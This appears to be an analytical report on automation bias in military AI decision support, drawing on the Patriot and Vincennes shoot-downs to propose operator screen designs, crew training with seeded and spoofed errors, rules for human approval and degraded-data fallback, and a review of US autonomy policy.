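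1. The algorithm receives a list of numbers, x, that describes the case. For an aircraft, it could include speed, height and the age of the data. The list also includes the operator's answer and the system's.
2. For each possible answer, it estimates the reward for choosing it as a weighted sum, x · θ. The weights θ come from earlier cases in which it chose that answer.
3. It adds a bonus, √(xᵀA⁻¹x), where A is a running record of those earlier cases. The bonus is large in unfamiliar situations and shrinks with experience.
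4. It picks the answer with the highest total. If the system's answer matches, the display marks the advice as deserving trust, and if not, it shows a warning. It treats the operator's answer the same way.
5. Once the outcome is known, it records the reward and updates θ and A.

The bonus makes the algorithm try answers it has little data on, which would be dangerous in a weapon system. Suppose "airliner" has an estimated reward of 0.70 and a bonus of 0.05, while "hostile" has 0.55 and 0.30. The algorithm picks "hostile", with a total of 0.85 against 0.75, only because it has less data on that answer. A military version should drop the bonus in live use, or subtract it so that answers with less data score lower.

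Henrique and Santos ran three versions of the algorithm on data from earlier experiments about speed dating, released defendants and bowel lesions. They report 10 to 38 per cent more reward. For the lesions, the published totals imply that doctors with AI advice were right 85 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87 per cent and the best version of the algorithm 96 per cent.

These results probably overstate what a crew would gain. The lesion data contain 8,619 diagnoses of only 504 lesions, so the average lesion appeared about 17 times. The algorithm may have learned some answers from earlier appearances of the same lesion, whereas an enemy aircraft usually appears once. The best version also differed between datasets, and a poor choice could greatly reduce accuracy. In one set of dating predictions, the best version was right 94 per cent of the time and the worst 40 per cent.

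The method also needs quick and correct feedback on every decision, so an unnoticed deception would train both the method and an operator to rely on false data. Henrique and Santos acknowledge that feedback may be late, noisy or missing, and they haven't tested the method with people making live decisions. For now, it is better suited to replays of exercises, where someone knows the correct answers, than to combat.

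Selective advice may also make the remaining errors more convincing. In the alien task without a timer, people who got immediate advice in only some cases followed more of the bad advice than people who got it every time. The timer removed this difference, apparently because hurried people already relied heavily on the advice. On a military screen, a visible warning is safer than hiding the advice permanently, because an operator may take a missing label to mean that nothing is wrong.

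### One screen for the aircraft decision

The invented air-defence operator has one minute to decide about a contact 80 kilometres away. A screen could combine these ideas for the operator as follows, with timings that are a starting point for tests.

| Time | What the screen shows | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 seconds | The contact's track, speed and height, and the age and state of each data source, but no label | Records "hostile", "airliner" or "cannot identify" |
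| 15–25 seconds | The system's label and confidence, the data indicator and one checkable reason | Compares the label with the first answer |
| 25–50 seconds | The quickest independent check still available | Calls the pilot or looks at a second radar |
| 50–60 seconds | Accept and reject buttons | Decides |

The contact appears immediately, with an alert if it is fast and heading for the base. Only the label, its confidence figure and the reason are hidden at first, and they appear after 15 seconds even if the operator hasn't answered. If the operator's first answer matches the label and the data are confirmed, the operator can skip the remaining steps and decide at once.

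The screen should block approval to fire when every source behind the "hostile" label is suspect, or when sources conflict and the operator hasn't opened the evidence on both sides. A warning that can be dismissed with one click would be weaker, because a hurried operator will dismiss it. A "not checked" status shouldn't block approval by itself, since some real attacks leave no time for a second source, but the accept button should carry a notice that nobody has confirmed the data. The operator should always be able to reject a recommendation. Accepting an "airliner" label needs no block, but the contact should still be monitored in case the transponder reply is false.

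The block creates a weakness, because an enemy who can make every feed look suspect could stop the battery from firing. The crew therefore needs a data source that the enemy can't easily disturb, and its commander must decide before the attack who may lift the block.

When the operator has ten seconds instead of a minute, or 20 contacts at once, they can't record a first answer for each contact. The screen should then show the label immediately, but keep the data indicator and the block, which take almost no time to read. People will probably follow more wrong labels in this mode, so the switch to this mode should be obvious on the screen and recorded in the log.

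Before a crew relies on the screen, a supervisor should compare it with a plain one in an exercise that includes spoofed data, measuring how often the crew over-relies and under-relies on each and how long each decision takes. If operators press "cannot identify" every time just to reveal the label, asking for a first answer only adds a 15-second delay, and the supervisor should remove that step.

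## Training crews to question the system, with lessons from Patriot and Aegis

A screen can show that nobody has checked the data, but the operator has to know how to respond. Two air-defence accidents show how much that depends on training. In 2003 a Patriot crew trusted its system's incorrect label and shot down a friendly aircraft. In 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes shot down an airliner although data in the ship's computers contradicted what the crew believed. Official inquiries found that both crews had followed their rules of engagement.

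### What the Patriot crew saw

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning from Iraq and descending towards an air base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at it. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. Its crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

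Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and its lack of an IFF response. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that may not have shown in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

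The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's own weapons or to false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to the aircraft's destruction at three minutes, but this isn't the time the crew had to decide.

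Waiting is easier to recommend in hindsight. A real anti-radiation missile would have hit the battery's radar, so a rule to fire early against one makes sense. But the system's label determined which rule applied, and once the screen showed a missile, the crew had little time to question whether it was one.

Patriot also shot down a US F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The RAF inquiry didn't cover that case, so its findings about the display and the time available apply only to the Tornado. Fox News describes a third incident, in which Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter and the fighter bombed the Patriot radar. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements. That matches two friendly aircraft and the nine Iraqi missiles Patriot appears to have shot down, so the percentage is based on only 11 engagements. It also excludes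 every friendly aircraft that flew past safely.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, it found that the system had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors. The board called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

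### What the Vincennes crew believed

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing some 290 people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system.

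Aegis recorded an aircraft that climbed steadily and sent code 6760 in Mode III, an identification friend or foe (IFF) mode that both civil and military aircraft use. But the crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

The F-14 identification began when a sailor saw a military code, Mode II 1100, that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner as it left the airport, but his readout stayed set to receive replies from around the airport and didn't follow the aircraft. Investigators think the code may have been a genuine reply from a military aircraft on the ground, with atmospheric conditions carrying the signal further than usual. The code never appeared again, but the crew kept treating the contact as an F-14, and an operator typed that label onto the large screen.

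In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the order to fire, another sailor reported that the aircraft was descending, though his console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without checking his own console, and the large screens the captain relied on couldn't show altitude as it changed. Three crew members later remembered altitudes that the recordings contradict.

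| When | One crew member's memory | Aegis recording |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 25 nautical miles away | 12,000 feet | 8,400 feet |
| Aircraft 15 nautical miles away | 7,700 feet | 11,000 feet |
| During the engagement | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,000 feet, climbing |

Some of these memories may have formed afterwards. Investigators traced one remembered altitude, 7,800 feet, to the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missile hit it, when it was falling into the sea. Navy medical experts suggested that the crew, under stress, had unconsciously fitted the evidence to the attack they expected, which the experts called "scenario fulfillment".

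The captain had known of a possible threat for less than four minutes and was also directing the gun battle. A gun had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment around the control room. One officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. The aircraft didn't answer radio warnings, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

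The crew's instructions also encouraged them to assume a threat. They had to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" until they learned otherwise. Under the rules, captains had to positively identify an aircraft before firing unless it showed hostile intent, and they did not have to absorb the first attack.

The investigation judged the crew adequately trained, but in a May exercise near the Philippines they had practised picking out 17 attacking aircraft from ordinary traffic mainly by using Mode IV, the encrypted IFF of friendly forces. That method can't distinguish an Iranian airliner from an Iranian fighter, because neither would send a valid reply. The ship had also left home early and missed two exercises that normally prepared crews for the Gulf.

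### Whether Aegis identified the airliner

The investigation supports the claim by Kahn and colleagues, in their CSET case studies, that Aegis worked correctly, but not their claim that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The system measured the climb and recorded the code correctly, but the code didn't prove that the aircraft was civilian, since Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III. People labeled the aircraft, first as "unknown assumed enemy" and then as "F-14".

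The investigation found that the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied on Aegis's data alone. Crowe was more doubtful, because without the F-14 label the contact would still have been a possible enemy that didn't answer. He also thought the false report of a descent was unlikely to have decided the outcome, but General George Crist, then head of Central Command, wrote that it may have been pivotal.

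Both crews needed the habit of checking a claim against a measurement, whether the claim came from software or a shipmate. The Patriot crew accepted a wrong label from their system. On the Vincennes, the F-14 identification also came from an instrument, but the later mistake was to believe a colleague without looking at the console. The adviser testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Training that only taught crews to be more suspicious of machines might have saved the Tornado, but it would have given the Vincennes crew another reason to ignore accurate altitude data.

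### Army and Navy doctrine

Patriot and Aegis offer similar levels of automation. Each can leave identification to people, identify contacts automatically, recommend an engagement, or fire unless somebody stops it. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy developed different habits for using these options. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and critics said Patriot training favoured rote drills over judgment. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors work on identifying a contact, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy manual warns them that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment may malfunction.

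There are good objections to this comparison. The manual dates from 1991, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned by 1988. It also instructs sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct IFF reply doesn't come. That instruction reflects scepticism about the equipment but gives crews little reason to hold fire. A ballistic missile leaves less time for discussion than most aircraft do, so an Army unit that copied the Navy's staffing and procedures might protect friendly aircraft better but stop fewer missiles. A handful of accidents, 15 years apart, can't show which doctrine leads to fewer mistakes.

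The comparison shows that the number of people involved is a poor guide to how much checking takes place. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong target. The Vincennes had a control room full of people, but the captain had moved his best air-warfare officer to a new post beside him and left a less experienced one at the coordinator's console. General Crist thought this had removed a second check on the reports reaching the captain.

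### Learning where the system fails

Training should begin with the system's known weaknesses, described as situations a crew could recognise. For example, a crew should learn that an aircraft descending towards its base with a broken transponder can look like an anti-radiation missile, not just that the classifier is sometimes wrong. The Tornado inquiry supports this step, since it listed the lack of training on false alarms among the contributory factors, but it didn't test whether such training would have prevented the accident. The contractor's study provides somewhat better support, since people who learned when an AI agent tended to fail used it more appropriately.

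The study of West Point cadets can't establish that education made them resist wrong advice, though people often cite it as evidence of that. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* reports that cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI, and that the academy had made humans and machines its academic theme for 2024–25. But nobody tested the same cadets before that year, so the headline's "can be trained" claims more than the study can support. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, said the result suggests training could be effective, which is a reasonable hope and enough to justify a trial.

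A unit could run that trial with its next course by drawing lots to decide which half of its operators go first, then giving everyone the same probe cases before the second half start. If the course cut the share of wrong recommendations that people accept from 18 to 8 per cent, roughly the gap between the public and the cadets, each half would need to judge about 180 wrong recommendations to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The number would be higher if each person judged several.

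### Practising without it

Crews should next practice identifying contacts from speed, height, route and radio replies, with the system's label switched off. They can then compare their own judgment with the label, and they keep up skills that fade when software does most of the identifying.

The clearest evidence of that fading comes from Patriot. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that found Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". The briefing attributes this to the choice of training rather than to automation as such, and the quoted passage gives no test scores. Kahn and colleagues describe a similar worry about airline pilots. Automation has made flying so much safer that pilots rarely have to take over,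 and they may do it badly when they must.

In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) extend the concern to commanders. They argue, without measuring this, that commanders' intuition develops through practice and weakens through deference. They also cite research that people accept 60 to 80 per cent of automated recommendations even when these are demonstrably wrong. That can't be a general rule, because the West Point cadets accepted far fewer wrong recommendations.

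Ordinary performance figures can hide a loss of skill. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time and a crew accepts every identification it makes, the crew will score 95 per cent whether its members could identify 90 per cent of contacts unaided or only 60. The difference appears when the software fails. A supervisor should therefore test the crew's unaided accuracy, perhaps monthly at first, and have them practise more often if it drops between tests. The Army briefing doesn't show how quickly the skills faded, so it is not enough to set the right interval.

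### Practising with seeded errors

Once crews can work unaided, the trainer restores the system's labels but makes some of them wrong. The two accidents suggest two kinds of error to plant. In one, the system labels a friendly aircraft a missile. In the other, the system is right, but a crew member, briefed in advance, announces that a climbing aircraft is diving. Admiral Crowe recommended that air-warfare officers confirm or correct important reports like this, especially just before the captain has to decide, and exercises can make this a habit.

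Too many planted errors can teach the wrong lesson. Suppose a warning sign, such as a missing transponder reply, accompanies 60 per cent of wrong labels and 5 per cent of right ones. If one label in five is wrong in the exercise, the chance that a label with the sign is wrong is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.75

and rejecting it is sensible. If only one label in 50 is wrong in service, the chance is

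(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.20

so an operator who rejects every such label will be wrong four times out of five. Trainers need frequent errors early on, or crews would hardly see any. They should say that the rate is artificial, teach crews to answer the sign with a check instead of a rejection, and finish with sessions at a realistic rate.

The inquiries support this step only indirectly, since they describe what the crews hadn't practised. Quick feedback also isn't enough by itself. People who got it in the income and exam prediction tasks still tended to follow more wrong advice when the software's advice came with an explanation.

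### Practising with spoofed or missing feeds

Planted errors teach crews to catch a wrong label. When a feed goes bad, crews have the harder task of working out which labels they can still trust. To practice this, the trainer could remove one set of IFF codes, cut the link to headquarters, or attach one aircraft's reply to another's track, as apparently happened on the Vincennes. The crew should then name the affected labels and find a way to check them without the faulty feed.

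Missing replies deserve particular attention because what they mean depends on the crew's own equipment, as on the Gettysburg. Suppose one in 100 contacts on a threatening path is hostile and hostile aircraft never reply. If 1 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to reply, a silent contact has about a 50 per cent chance of being hostile. If the battery lacks some codes and 10 per cent of friendly aircraft appear silent, the chance drops to about 9 per cent. The Patriot battery was similarly weakened by missing codes and communications, but nothing in the inquiry's summary suggests that its crew had practised fighting without them.

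The accidents show that such conditions occur in war, but not that rehearsing them helps crews handle a new deception. Trainers should therefore keep some scenarios out of practice and use them to test whether a crew can catch unfamiliar kinds of spoofing or has only memorised the exercises.

### Reviewing acceptances and overrides

After an exercise, the crew should review every recommendation, including the ones it accepted correctly. An operator who accepted a correct label without opening a second source may have been lucky. Reviewing 40 recommendations at three minutes each takes two hours. In real operations, a unit will usually have time to review only a sample, which should be chosen partly at random so that it includes some uneventful acceptances.

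The review must use recordings. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that in the Vincennes case, the Pentagon first said the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor, but the investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor. A review based on the crew's memories could have concluded that they had read the situation correctly. Investigators still couldn't determine what the captain and his two senior officers did at their displays, because Aegis didn't keep retrievable data on it. Training logs should cover those displays too.

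Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also propose that commanders record their reasoning and that colleagues deliberately challenge it. Both practices seem useful in a review, though they don't test either in their article.

### Moving to fallback mode and back

A fallback mode, such as identifying contacts by hand, protects a crew only if they can still do the work. A psychologist with long experience of Patriot observed that the human aspects of automation are often the hardest to resolve (CNAS, 2017). Commanders should first settle who may order the switch to the fallback mode, and crews should then rehearse making the switch under a heavy workload.

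The crew's first problem is that some contacts already on the screen have labels based on data it no longer trusts. Identifying 12 contacts again by hand, at 30 seconds each, takes six minutes, and an aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 90 kilometres in that time. The crew therefore has to start with the closest contacts heading towards it and mark the other labels as doubtful until it can check them. On the Vincennes, the F-14 label remained after the single reading behind it had ended, and a change of mode can leave a whole screen of such labels.

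Crews need to practice returning to normal as much as they practice working through an outage. They should first confirm that the feed works again by checking it against contacts they have identified another way. For a while they should keep identifying contacts by hand and compare their answers with the system's. They also have to recheck identifications they made during the outage, because a tired crew working by hand will have made mistakes, and the restored system may display those mistakes as facts.

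## Deciding in advance what people must decide

Normal operation needs as much preparation as the switch to fallback mode. Before the first contact appears, someone has to settle which actions need a person's approval, because a crew can't debate the question when a missile is 20 seconds away.

### Three ways to divide the work

A human can be in the loop, approving every action, or on the loop, able to stop the system. A commander can also set limits beforehand and let the system act alone within them. The limits might cover place, time, type of target and number of actions. For example, for the next two hours a ship's system might be allowed to fire up to eight times at objects that come within 20 kilometres, fly towards the ship below 100 metres and exceed 600 metres per second.

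The argument for having a person approve every action is that hesitation does no irreversible harm and the person may know something the software doesn't. An article in War on the Rocks imagines a case for which nobody could have written a limit in advance. An enemy commander who can lawfully be struck is in touch with a faction exploring a ceasefire. Striking him would almost certainly end the talks, but he is about to move and the attackers may lose track of him.

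Supervision is stronger than case-by-case approval when attacks arrive faster than a person can approve each response. Supervisors can also skip routine cases and concentrate on unusual ones, provided they still notice the unusual ones after a long run of good results.

Limits set beforehand let people use their judgment when they have hours instead of seconds. Automated air defences already work roughly this way. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how F/A-18 pilots on US aircraft carriers keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. This example is a good argument against putting a person in every loop, but a system that identifies targets in war hasn't done the same task many times, as the aircraft's computer has, and an enemy may be feeding it false data.

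An invented example shows how the arrangements fail in different ways. Suppose a ship's system raises 100 alarms in wartime, 90 for missiles and 10 for friendly or civilian aircraft. A person decides in time in 60 per cent of cases and, on a generous assumption, is always right in those cases. The limits rule out nine of the ten aircraft but also, by mistake, five of the missiles.

| Arrangement | Missiles the ship doesn't fire at | Aircraft the ship fires at |
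|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 36 | 0 |
| A person supervises and can stop it | 0 | 4 |
| The system acts alone within limits | 5 | 1 |
| The system acts alone without limits | 0 | 10 |

If a ship combines limits with a supervisor, the average number of aircraft it fires at drops to 0.4, but five missiles still get no response.

The best arrangement depends on the traffic around the ship. If only one alarm in 100 is a missile, supervision alone would lead the ship to fire at about 40 aircraft, and adding the limits would reduce that to about ten. Requiring approval would prevent it from firing at any aircraft, but with a 40 per cent chance that it fails to respond to the missile. A ship that sails from a war zone into a busy strait may therefore need a different arrangement, even with the same crew and software.

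### Whether approval becomes a fiction

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that people who approve an AI system's output add little unless they redo its work, in which case the military loses much of the speed it paid for. The article says militaries should be honest about where oversight is only for show, though it doesn't claim that this is always the case.

The dilemma is real but overstated, because checking an answer is often much quicker than finding it. Software may search thousands of images to find one building, which a person can then check in a recent photograph within minutes. A commander can also measure whether a crew's approval is a real check by counting how many wrong probe cases it catches. A crew that catches 80 of 100 is reviewing the cases effectively, while one that catches only two is not, even if it follows the written procedure.

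Kahn warns that just putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, argues that speed can turn human judgment into a procedure without actual reflection. Marijan proposes giving commanders and operators the training, time and authority to question the system's recommendations. The simplest way to give them time is to slow the tempo.

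War on the Rocks argues for redesigning oversight. It concedes that current review can't keep up with 1,000 strikes a day, and urges allied governments to agree now which judgments people should keep making. It also proposes using AI in the review itself, to find relevant precedents, warn of objections from coalition partners and challenge every recommendation as a "live red team".

A red team like that could help with legal and political questions that a tired staff might forget. It would help much less with false data if it used the same database as the system it criticises, and somebody would still need time to read its objections. The proposal is worth testing, but a unit shouldn't shorten human checks before the results are known.

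The strongest objection to both replies is that an opponent may not require human approval. The Cipher Brief article argues that such an opponent would act orders of magnitude faster. American planners take this seriously. According to a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting on Mail.ru, US targeting doctrine revised in April describes systems in which AI can initiate actions while people monitor it. The doctrine adds that the speed of future fighting and adversaries' progress may require fully autonomous systems, but it warns against relying too much on AI output without human control.

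How much the opponent gains depends on the task. A few seconds can decide whether a ship survives a missile, but they make no difference when the target is a bridge. An army that acts without checks also makes mistakes faster. If a fifth of the apparent rocket launchers in an area are wooden decoys, an army that fires 100 missiles at them without checking will waste about 20, possibly before anyone notices the pattern. War on the Rocks adds that restraint helps democracies hold alliances together and keep public support. That's plausible, but much harder to measure than a lead of a few seconds.

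### A missile, a bridge and a network

Suppose a missile appears 20 kilometres from a ship and flies towards it at one kilometre per second. An interceptor of the same speed must meet it at least five kilometres out, so the ship has to fire within ten seconds. If the system needs four seconds to track the missile, a person has six seconds left, which is enough to press a button but not to make a radio call.

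The ship's own radar measures the object's speed, however, and no airliner flies at one kilometre per second. An infrared camera could confirm within moments that something very hot is coming. The system can therefore reasonably act alone, within narrow limits and with someone able to stop it. If the missile flies at only 250 metres per second, the person has about 50 seconds, but speed no longer distinguishes the missile from an aircraft, so the system should fire only with a person's approval. While they decide, the ship can turn, jam the missile's guidance or launch decoys, none of which would kill anybody on an airliner.

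The commander has to test the limits against friendly and civilian traffic before using them. A Tornado jet coming in to land met Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, even though those criteria had also looked like a sensible description of a threat.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave senators a harder example in May. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes him on a planned space-based interceptor that would try to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys. In that time, a harmless launch could be mistaken for an attack; in 1995, a Norwegian research rocket looked like a Trident missile on Russian radar. The interceptor's limits would at least have to stop it from firing at launches that a country has announced, and somebody would have to make sure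 the announcements reached the system.

If a strike on a bridge can wait a day, it should get full human approval after an independent check. The strike can't be undone, a recent photograph is easy to obtain, and faster software gains the attacker almost nothing. But the time available depends on the purpose of the strike. If the aim is to stop a column that will cross at noon, the strike can wait only until noon.

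In a network intrusion, the commander can often let the system act first. Suppose software detects a laptop copying thousands of files to an unknown address at 3 a.m. It can disconnect the laptop immediately, and a technician can reconnect it later that morning if the alarm was false. Sensible limits might allow 20 such disconnections an hour and exclude computers that run radars or medical equipment. Even if all its data were false, the system could then disconnect only 20 laptops before a person had to check what was happening.

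The Cipher Brief article presents network defence as the clearest case for removing human review. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time attackers take to exploit a software flaw after its disclosure. That average fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and the tracker projects one minute by 2028. These figures support quick action, but they don't show how often human review caused a defender to lose.

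Some defensive actions are also safer than others. Disconnecting a laptop is easy to reverse, but a faulty AI-written repair could disable every computer that installs it. Pentagon software rules that took effect on 8 September take the opposite approach to the article's. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, they treat AI-generated code as unverified and require a person to approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety. A unit could keep that approval and still move quickly by isolating the threatened computers while someone reviews the repair. Attacking the intruder's computers needs approval too, because the computers the attack seems to come from may belong to an innocent third party.

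### A rule from three questions

The three cases suggest a rule based on how much time there is to decide, whether an error can be undone, and whether anyone can check the data independently. The table is a proposal drawn from these cases and from the evidence on time pressure and false data, not from any official text.

| Time for a useful check? | Can the error be undone? | Independent check of the data? | Arrangement |
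|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | A person approves each action after the check |
| Yes | No | No | Wait for a source, unless a named senior officer accepts the risk |
| Yes | Yes | Either | The system acts, and a person supervises |
| No | Yes | Either | The system acts alone within limits, and a person reviews it afterwards |
| No | No | Yes, automatic | The system acts alone within narrow limits, only in defence |
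| No | No | No | Take reversible steps and hold fire |

"Useful" means that the check could change the decision. Six seconds with a missile leaves time for an approval, but hardly for a check.

Holding fire in the last case could get a ship's crew killed. A commander may be able to avoid that choice by preparing an independent check, such as a second type of sensor. The commander could also reduce the chance of a mistake by moving friendly aircraft out of the area and warning airlines to avoid it. If neither is possible, the commander may decide to accept the risk of firing, but should do so in writing before the patrol rather than leave the decision to a default setting.

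An enemy can manipulate whether a crew has time to decide. If 20 cheap drones can push the crew from approving each shot to letting the system act alone, the enemy can choose when human approval stops. A crowded screen should therefore never extend the system's authority beyond the limits already in force. Within those limits, the system can handle objects that are unmistakably missiles, which leaves people more time for the rest.

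### Rules for when the data go bad

The right arrangement can change within minutes if an enemy corrupts a data feed, so a unit needs to know in advance who declares the data degraded, what triggers the declaration, what authority is withdrawn and what restores it. The rules below are also a proposal, and every number in them needs testing.

| Trigger | Who declares it | Authority withdrawn | What restores it |
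|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent sources disagree about a contact | The operator | Action on that contact based on the system's label | A third source that shares neither feed |
| Three such conflicts in an hour | The software, automatically | All automatic action that uses those feeds | The watch officer, after someone finds the cause |
| Satellite navigation is lost or shows false positions | Any operator, or the software | Automatic action that uses those positions | 30 minutes of agreement with radar or landmarks |
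| A crew misses 4 of 20 wrong probe cases | The supervisor | Approval by one person alone | A new set of probes, after rest or training |

Anyone on the crew should be able to declare a problem, but only a named officer should be able to declare it resolved. A junior operator who sees a ship's reported position moving across dry land shouldn't need a colonel's approval before the system stops using that position.

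The thresholds should be high enough that ordinary mistakes rarely trigger them. If a crew handles 200 contacts a day, evenly spread, and two sources disagree about 1 per cent of them for innocent reasons, three conflicts would fall within an hour only two or three times a year. A crew that normally misses 5 per cent of probe cases has a 1.6 per cent chance of missing four or more out of 20. That chance is 98 per cent if its miss rate has risen to 40 per cent, but 59 per cent if the rate has risen only to 20 per cent, so the trigger would often fail to catch a smaller decline.

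Probe cases are also too slow to catch a feed that went bad this morning. A transponder on a mast in a known position gives quicker warning, because if the screen shows the mast moving, the position data must be wrong. Each transponder tests only the signals around its mast, so a unit that covers a large area would need several of them.

The unit should withdraw the system's authority only for actions that depend on the bad data. If satellite navigation fails, a ship's system can still fire at a fast object that its own radar is tracking, provided the firing doesn't rely on satellite positions. The unit should restore authority more slowly than it withdrew it, and in steps. The system might first make recommendations, then act under supervision, and finally act alone.

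A weapon that loses its radio link to its operator should have no more authority than it had before. If it were allowed to carry on by itself, an enemy could remove human control by jamming the link.

### If the enemy triggers the fallback on purpose

Jamming is cheap, so an enemy may trigger a fallback just to slow the crew down. Whether the fallback is still worth having depends on how well the crew performs in that mode. Suppose an air-defence crew stops the following shares of attacks.

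| Mode and data | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| Normal mode, good data | 95% |
| Fallback mode | 80% |
| Normal mode, false data | 40% |

If q is the chance that the data are false, the fallback stops more attacks when

0.80 > 0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.40 × q

which means that q is greater than about 0.27. The crew should switch if it thinks there is more than about a one-in-four chance that the data are false. The calculation counts only the attacks it stops, and the risk of shooting at an airliner could justify switching earlier.

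By the same figures, an enemy who triggers the fallback gets 15 more attacks in every 100 through, while one who deceives a crew that stays in normal mode gets 55 more through. The fallback is therefore worth having even if the enemy can trigger it at will, although the 15 additional attacks still matter.

Practice reduces that loss. If training raises the crew's success in fallback mode to 90 per cent, forcing the switch gains the enemy only five more successful attacks in 100, and the crew can justify switching at a 9 per cent suspicion. An enemy could still alternate jamming with 20 minutes of quiet, so that the crew never gets the 30 clean minutes it needs. The watch officer may then have to restore authority for some contacts by checking each one separately, or stay in fallback mode for the whole battle. Keeping the exact thresholds secret also helps, though an enemy who watches the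 crew react to jamming may work them out.

### What official texts require

Official texts specify much less than this about what people must decide. The main American one is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and updated it in January 2023 without changing its core, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The directive requires extensive testing and reviews, and designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in Navy Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026).

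That phrase doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Kahn explains that US policymakers chose it deliberately to cover the full range of systems in which the military might use AI. The flexibility makes sense because the right level of judgment differs between a missile and a bridge. But a commander can't tell from the phrase whether 20 seconds is enough for a review, and the directive doesn't cover software that only recommends targets.

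The directive may soon change. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by late November the Pentagon didn't appear to have announced a new version. Michael had told senators in May that the policy "absolutely needs updating", citing new capabilities, the threat and lessons from Iran. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned Hegseth in a letter a week after the memorandum that a rushed revision could endanger American and allied troops. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgment.

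How closely the Pentagon follows its guidance matters as much as what the guidance says. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. A unit can't withdraw authority from a failing system if nobody is monitoring it. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole programme, and some were at an early stage. KJZZ also reports that the office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

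Kahn notes that two international texts deal directly with automation bias: the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a set of non-binding commitments that the United States launched in 2023, and the draft text of the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. Kahn was writing in November 2025, so the draft's wording may have changed since.

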